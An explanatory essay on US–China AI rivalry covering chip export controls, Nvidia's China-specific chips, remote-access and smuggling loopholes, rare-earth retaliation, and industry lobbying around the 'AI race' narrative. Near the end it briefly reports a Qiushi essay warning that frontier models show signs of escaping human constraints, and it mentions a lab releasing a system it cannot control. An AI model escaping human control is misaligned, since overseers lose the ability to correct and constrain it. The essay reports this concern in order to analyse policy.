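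| Applications | Staff habits, stored work and links to other software | Months to years |
| Cloud | Stored data, security settings and software that uses the provider's own tools | Often years |
| Chips | Low-level software and usually the servers | Months for inference, longer for training |
| Buildings and power | Often little, since another company can move in | Depends on the lease |

Models are the easiest part of an AI system to replace. Many providers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can sometimes switch by changing a few lines of code. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI lost its early lead among businesses, with its share of use falling from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025 while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. But Menlo also found that only 11% of businesses had changed provider in the previous year, so customers may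 stay out of habit even when they could leave.

Moving to another cloud is hard because a company or ministry has to copy its data, rewrite any software that uses its old provider's databases, and check that everything is still secure. Governments can lower some of the costs. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will forbid cloud companies from charging customers for switching, but customers will still have to pay their own engineers to do the work.

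Switching to another company's chips can be hard even for experts. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips, and that the attempt had failed despite help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). A country that mainly runs finished models would therefore find it easier to leave Nvidia than one that trains its own.

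A government can remove an established foreign supplier from its telecoms networks if it accepts the cost. In July 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. BT, the largest, expected the order and earlier limits on Huawei to cost it about £500 million. Huawei's early market share delayed its removal by several years but did not prevent it.

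AI customers have to replace their chips every few years, so they can regularly change suppliers. Most will probably stay with American chips for now, because Huawei can't make enough for its customers in China. If Huawei overcame that shortage, a country that already used Chinese models and Huawei networks could switch more easily than one that had bought the whole American package.

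## How do governments use chip companies against each other?

A country that relies on a foreign supplier also depends on that supplier's government. The US government decides which chips Nvidia and other companies may sell to China. The Chinese government limits how many American chips Chinese companies may buy, and restricts exports of rare earths, metals that foreign factories need to make powerful magnets.

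### How a network becomes a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how ordinary business decisions can give a government this kind of power. They treat the world economy as a set of networks, in which companies, banks or cables are the nodes. A few nodes become hubs, with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most and because many services become more useful as more people use them. A hub company also learns more from its many partners, which attracts others.

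SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, became a hub for world finance by accident. Its founding banks wanted something faster and more secure than telex. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A government with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

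To use either power, a government needs physical or legal control over the hub. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to cooperate. A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders, and these vary by field. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its European allies could both monitor banks through SWIFT and exclude them from it. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

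Governments can restrict rivals' access to advanced chips because a few companies dominate the industry. Programmers learn Nvidia's software because other programmers use it, and TSMC improves its factories by filling more orders than anyone else. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia has 88% of the market for graphics processors used in AI. Although TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Washington claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and it used this claim in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Washington found it harder to control ASML's chipmaking machines alone, so it persuaded the Dutch government to restrict their export.

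Governments can use chips more effectively to cut off a rival than to monitor one, because Nvidia normally cannot see what a customer runs on a processor it has sold. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. China's internet regulator soon summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip sold in China. Nvidia denied the allegation, but the proposal had given Chinese buyers another reason to distrust American chips.

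### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. One aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", in the words of *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia has since offered China a series of chips that the rules allowed at the time.

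| Chip | Period | Why Washington allowed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 2022–23 | Slower links between chips | Washington tightened its rules in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024–25 | About 15% of an H100's computing capacity | Washington blocked it in April 2025 and relented in July, then Beijing discouraged purchases |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 2025 | Slower, ordinary graphics memory | Beijing told large companies to stop buying it |
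| H200 | 2026 | A change of policy | Beijing limited imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping it |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 2026 | Less powerful than the H200 | Chinese companies ordered over 3 million |

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its calculating power the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults officials for relying too much on link speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

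In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 to have a TPP of about 2,400 but gave it slightly faster memory than the H100. Inference, or running a finished model, often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the H20 was still useful for it.

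In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China by telling the company that it needed a licence to export them. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. In August, the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

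By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20, both because of security concerns and because Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025.

Trump then announced in December that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same peak computing capacity as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but now reviews each application separately.

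Nvidia's sales of a product to China cannot exceed half its sales of that product in the United States. Chinese importers must also screen their customers and prevent banned users from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, so they travel from Taiwan to China through the United States. This lets Washington charge a 25% import tariff on them. It could not tax the sales to China directly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

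The change followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang argued that American companies could hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them. Every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the H200 helps China build better frontier models and that the conditions are hard to enforce. The chips would help Chinese labs as soon as they were installed, whereas any damage to Huawei would take years and would happen only if China let the sales continue.

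### Why 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China did not let the sales continue on a large scale. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. They wanted companies to use these for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. This would let Chinese labs train on better chips while reserving most of the inference market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

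By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile has about half as much computing capacity as all the AI chips that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones.

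On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipments to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per H200. At that price, the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or not yet counted them as revenue. The estimate could also be too high.

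China's limits alone could explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to add to the chips already in storage. But the company also faced an American investigation into its compliance with export rules. Whatever the reason, neither government could do Nvidia much harm by closing the Chinese market, because its sales elsewhere had grown so fast. The licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, whereas China had brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue before the controls.

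Nvidia may not have lost the Chinese market entirely. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which the American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders may not become sales, since Beijing has blocked a similar card before.

### Renting what they cannot buy

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent one in another country. For nearly twenty years the Commerce Department has held that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. Washington therefore had authority over the chips but no clear power over who used them. It was in a similar position with the internet, according to Farrell and Newman's study.

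Chinese companies found this gap in the export controls early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on an American blacklist, rented Nvidia A100s through third parties. When Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, CNAS (2023) listed cloud access among the problems the new rules had not solved.

The business later grew much larger. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented their capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

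Some Chinese companies may have bought chips for their own foreign data centres. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence for such chips anywhere outside the United States, and had needed one since 2023. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwell chips without a licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the bureau did not order data centres to switch off chips received without a valid licence.

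The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses existing powers over chips. It requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.

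"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so the limit would cover a training run of that size but not a small inference service.

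A data centre also needs a licence if it starts with other customers and later rents this much capacity to a Chinese company. Operators who already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one or face future restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens measures such as import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, so ByteDance could keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's feed. But the same chips can train a language model, so a data-centre operator has to know what its customer is doing, and the customer may have a reason to lie about it. The rule also applies only when chips move between countries or users, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

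### The dispute over Nvidia's compliance

The rule is also connected to Huang's resignation in November through Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. Huang stepped down while facing allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom TechSpot describes as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The allegations matter for export controls because officials want to know how carefully Nvidia checked where the chips' computing power went.

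US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 November that Washington had asked Nvidia who oversaw its compliance with export rules and how senior the people who knew of possible failures were, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nvidia's board had already set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls. A violation could be hard to prove if a company only rented out chips, because the law was unclear. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the government's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements are contestable.

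American officials also disagreed among themselves. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of obstructing action on Megaspeed for months. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as evidence that the White House had forced Commerce to publish it. Farrell and Newman's theory requires a state to have suitable institutions, but here two departments wanted to use them differently.

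### How chips get through

Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a country that faces fewer restrictions, misstate the contents or destination, and send the servers on to China. Nobody can count these shipments directly, so estimates vary widely. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is more than five times the bottom, and CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

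Criminal cases provide firmer evidence of smaller amounts. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. They announced the case the day Trump approved H200 sales to China. In July 2025 the Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20.

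Prices suggest that smuggling continues but falls well short of demand. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. The eight chips alone would cost about $216,000 at the price Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese customers, and the server's other parts do not account for most of the difference. Sellers also offered servers with Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, for over 20 million yuan.

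Huawei instead evaded the controls at the manufacturing stage. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than 2 million pieces of silicon for AI chips from TSMC. Each of Huawei's 910C chips contains two such pieces, so this was enough for about a million chips, more than Huawei planned to make in 2026. TSMC stopped supplying the customer involved after discovering a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei product.

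The US government responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is based in China or another country where AI chip exports require a licence. This little-noticed change could matter as much as the limits on renting, because one front company buying from TSMC can obtain as much computing power as thousands of smuggled crates would provide.

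### China's countermeasures

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths. The ores exist in many countries, but China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes most of the strong magnets used in car motors, missiles, robots and factory equipment. Refining is difficult and polluting, and Chinese companies sold so cheaply that foreign competitors had little reason to build plants. Buyers came to depend on China, as they had on Nvidia and TSMC, and Beijing later developed a licensing system that let it cut those buyers off.

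*China's Long Economic War* (Liu, 2025) describes how Beijing has used export controls more broadly over time. After Washington restricted more chip exports in December 2024, China banned sales to the United States of several metals, including gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In May it stopped buying American soybeans, but this relied on its size as a customer, which Farrell and Newman treat as a different kind of power from control over a hub.

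The April controls quickly cut China's magnet exports, which in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked parts. Washington had meanwhile restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Beijing used the shortage to get that restriction lifted in July, as part of a deal in which it agreed to speed up rare-earth licences.

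In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China responded in October with controls on five more rare earths and on processing technology. It also planned to require a licence for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, a rule that closely resembled the American claim to control foreign chips made with American technology. China would review applications involving the most advanced chips individually. In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, both governments suspended these measures for a year, but China kept its April licensing system.

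Chip companies in smaller countries can also become involved. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the company would move technology and production to China. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips and packages most of them in China. China blocked exports of those chips, and within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

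Farrell now argues that the United States has to adapt to a world in which other powers hold chokepoints too. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" in rare earths.

China's limits on rare earths do damage sooner than America's limits on chips. A car factory without rare-earth magnets may have to close within weeks, whereas a data centre without new chips keeps running on its old ones and falls behind over years. Rare earths therefore give Beijing more leverage in a short dispute. In the long run, Chinese rare earths should be easier to replace, because the refining methods are well known and foreign companies can build plants if governments guarantee them a price, as the US Defense Department did for the American producer MP Materials in July 2025. China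 could not copy ASML's machines and TSMC's experience as quickly, however much it spent.

### Do the controls work?

China has far less computing power than it would have bought in an open market. Its companies had the money to order millions of American chips, and they still pay several times the normal price for smuggled ones. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips supports his claim.

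Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told Global Times, a state media outlet with reason to play down the damage, that existing H20s and H200s could support companies' current operations for six to twelve months. Chen thought that Huawei and Cambricon processors could already handle many inference tasks, but acknowledged that training the next generation of leading models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

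Chip controls seem to have held back Chinese models less than Chinese compute. The United States has perhaps seven to nine times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Smuggling, rental, distillation, good engineering and chips stockpiled before each new rule partly explain this. The small gap is therefore better evidence of the effect of leaky controls than of what strict ones would do. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a lab can serve, which comparisons of the best models do not measure.

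American export controls have encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little commercial reason to accept slower processors and less reliable software. Once Washington could cut off their supply at any time, a second supplier became worth those drawbacks. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a more advanced process than the American rules were meant to allow. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times that of a year earlier.

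But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. It created a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy in 2015. Beijing's response to the H200 also weakens the claim that freer sales would stop this effort. When Washington offered better chips, Chinese officials limited purchases to protect demand for domestic ones. They evidently agreed with Huang that Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei, so they were unlikely to allow enough sales for the strategy to work.

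Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei cannot make enough chips for all of them without advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which Washington and its allies also restrict. While the equipment controls hold, Chinese companies have a strong reason to buy domestic chips but cannot get enough of them. If those controls failed, the chip ban would help the Chinese chip industry, which could then grow quickly.

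Rhodium Group's *All In* described the tighter rules of October 2023 as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China hurried to replace American technology. The outcome now depends heavily on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype machine that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips with it. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

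## How do companies influence their governments' view of the rivalry?

How strictly a government controls chip exports or regulates AI depends partly on what its officials think the rivalry is about. Many officials in Washington accept the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them will win decisively. American AI companies have spent years promoting it.

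Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies influenced the US government's view of the rivalry. The article draws heavily on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The evidence consists of advertisements, essays, congressional testimony, policy submissions, donations, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists. It is good evidence of who promoted the race narrative and what they asked for, but it cannot establish whether they believed it or whether officials would have acted differently without them.

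### How the race narrative spread

American fears of losing to China grew in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

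In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

Palantir and Scale AI used the rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls the following year.

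After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

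By September 2026 the narrative had become inconvenient for some of the people who had spread it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to the country's adversaries, but he now said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A day later Trump played down the need for new rules because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

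Companies helped create the narrative of an AI cold war, but He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, attribute it largely to governments and policy pundits. China's 2017 AI plan and growing military would probably have worried the US government whatever US technology companies said.

Invoking China doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly on the ground that it singled out large models rather than risky uses. The next year, according to Lawfare, lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was important to the race with China. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

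### Why companies draw opposite conclusions from it

Companies that agree on the need to beat China want very different policies.

| Company | What it wants | Its stated reason | Its commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | It competes with Chinese labs and sells no chips |
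| Nvidia | Wider chip sales | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | It earns money from the sales |
| OpenAI | Faster building and relief from state laws | American AI must prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | It needs more compute and wants fewer rules to comply with |
| Meta | Lighter regulation | Differing state laws would let China surge ahead | It would have to follow those laws |

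Meta funds an advocacy group called the American Edge Project. In 2025 the group ran advertisements on Facebook and television telling Americans to protect their "competitive edge".

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree partly about how a country would win the AI race. If the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance, every advanced chip sold to China is a danger. If AGI is far off, the winner is the country whose technology most people use, and refusing to sell chips means losing customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and the White House was sympathetic to Nvidia's lobbying for H200 sales.

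All four positions suit the companies that hold them. The companies may still be sincere, since people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join a company like Anthropic. Anthropic also supports safety rules that would bind it. Its opponents reply that regulation protects established companies from newcomers, which could make such rules profitable for Anthropic.

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) finds a contradiction between slowing AI down for safety and trying to outrun China, and notes that many influential people want to believe in both. The two aims are compatible if chip controls lengthen American labs' lead, because the labs could then use some of that time for safety work. But a lab under pressure from its American competitors may use the time to build a stronger model instead.

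### How companies reach decision-makers

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and invoked it in every proposal, including its request for looser copyright rules. The company also offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government and criticised the "patchwork" of state laws. Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad.

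Trump's final AI plan gave the companies much of what they wanted, including faster permits for data centres and pressure on states not to regulate AI. But Trump had ordered a plan to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" before the companies made their submissions, so they may have influenced its details more than its overall direction.

Companies also gain influence when governments hire people who share their views. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Vice President JD Vance once worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

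The Biden administration drew on a different network. Several officials who worked on the 2022 chip controls had connections to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The foundation Open Philanthropy helped fund that centre, the research organisation RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, also co-wrote *When the Chips are Down* with three others.

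Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. Their combined $6 million was 2.5% of the $239 million the fund raised, so the donations are better evidence that the companies wanted good relations with the new president than that they bought a policy.

### What the election money bought

AI companies and their investors went further in the 2026 US congressional elections, using super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. They followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Much of Fairshake's influence comes from legislators' fear of becoming its next target, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

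Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists among the network's biggest donors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

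Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Stan reports total spending of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of the industry. Advocates of stricter rules therefore appear to have spent more in the federal races. Neither total covers state elections, where Meta has two super PACs of its own.

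The two networks spent over $20 million on a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats, Sledge found. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

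Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but many other Republicans lost too, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the money helped. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. The poll is compatible with Hashim's view, because a voter who dislikes data centres may have planned to vote Democratic anyway.

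Hashim expects the new Congress to be much more willing to pass strong AI laws, though Trump could veto them. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Temporary local bans may be the bigger immediate risk for the companies. Goldman Sachs warned investors that such bans could affect about 45% of planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

### Does beating China require fewer rules?

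Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the country that moves faster ends up more secure. Abiri disputes all three assumptions.

Leads in AI are short because techniques spread quickly. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Most of the evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes from environmental law, where one review found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. Clear rules can even help companies that hesitate because they don't know what they could be liable for.

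Abiri argues that weaker oversight makes it easier to use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, and later for biological weapons. A company in a hurry could also release a system it cannot control. If the United States and China each remove safeguards because the other might, each faces danger from the other's systems as well as its own. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

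The strongest reply is that the rivalry is real and that even a short lead can be valuable. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Armies already use AI to choose targets, so a six-month lead could matter a great deal if a war began during that time. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, a rule that delayed every American release by three months would cut that lead by a third to a half. We can't judge from studies of car-exhaust standards whether that loss would be acceptable.

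The delay would not necessarily add up from one model to the next, since a lab can train a new model while it tests the last one. Many proposed rules would delay a model by less than three months. A duty to report accidents hardly slows development, and a duty to protect models from theft could lengthen America's lead. The reply is strongest against rules that stop companies from building or releasing something. By that standard, the local bans on data centres threaten the American lead more than most AI safety laws do.

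China also competes over the rules for AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign on AI governance that includes the United Nations. If Washington treats all regulation as a handicap, it will have less to offer countries that want rules.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China competes with the United States in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper, People's Daily, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. The stronger American claim is that Beijing is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field.

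China's published plans do not support that claim. The AI+ programme for spreading AI through the economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan from March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI". China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, which mattered because whole economies adopted them.

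China's AI funding is also modest for a race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry. The bank spread this over five years, or about $28 billion a year, which is less than Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Zhipu, one of the most ambitious Chinese labs, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's scarce chips in one national project, which it probably would do if it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

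The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. But Chinese researchers disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it and thinks that AI must learn by acting in the physical world.

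Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and use in machines, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. Those constraints make the developers' intentions hard to infer. A lab that can't buy enough chips for a very large training run will concentrate on efficiency whether or not it wants superintelligence, and might change its focus if it got the chips.

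In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, but see it as a danger rather than a prize. A single essay does not commit the government to anything, and fear of the technology could also give China a reason not to let America control it alone.

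Beijing could be running a secret programme, but a large one would be hard to hide because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips, which Chinese companies are already short of.

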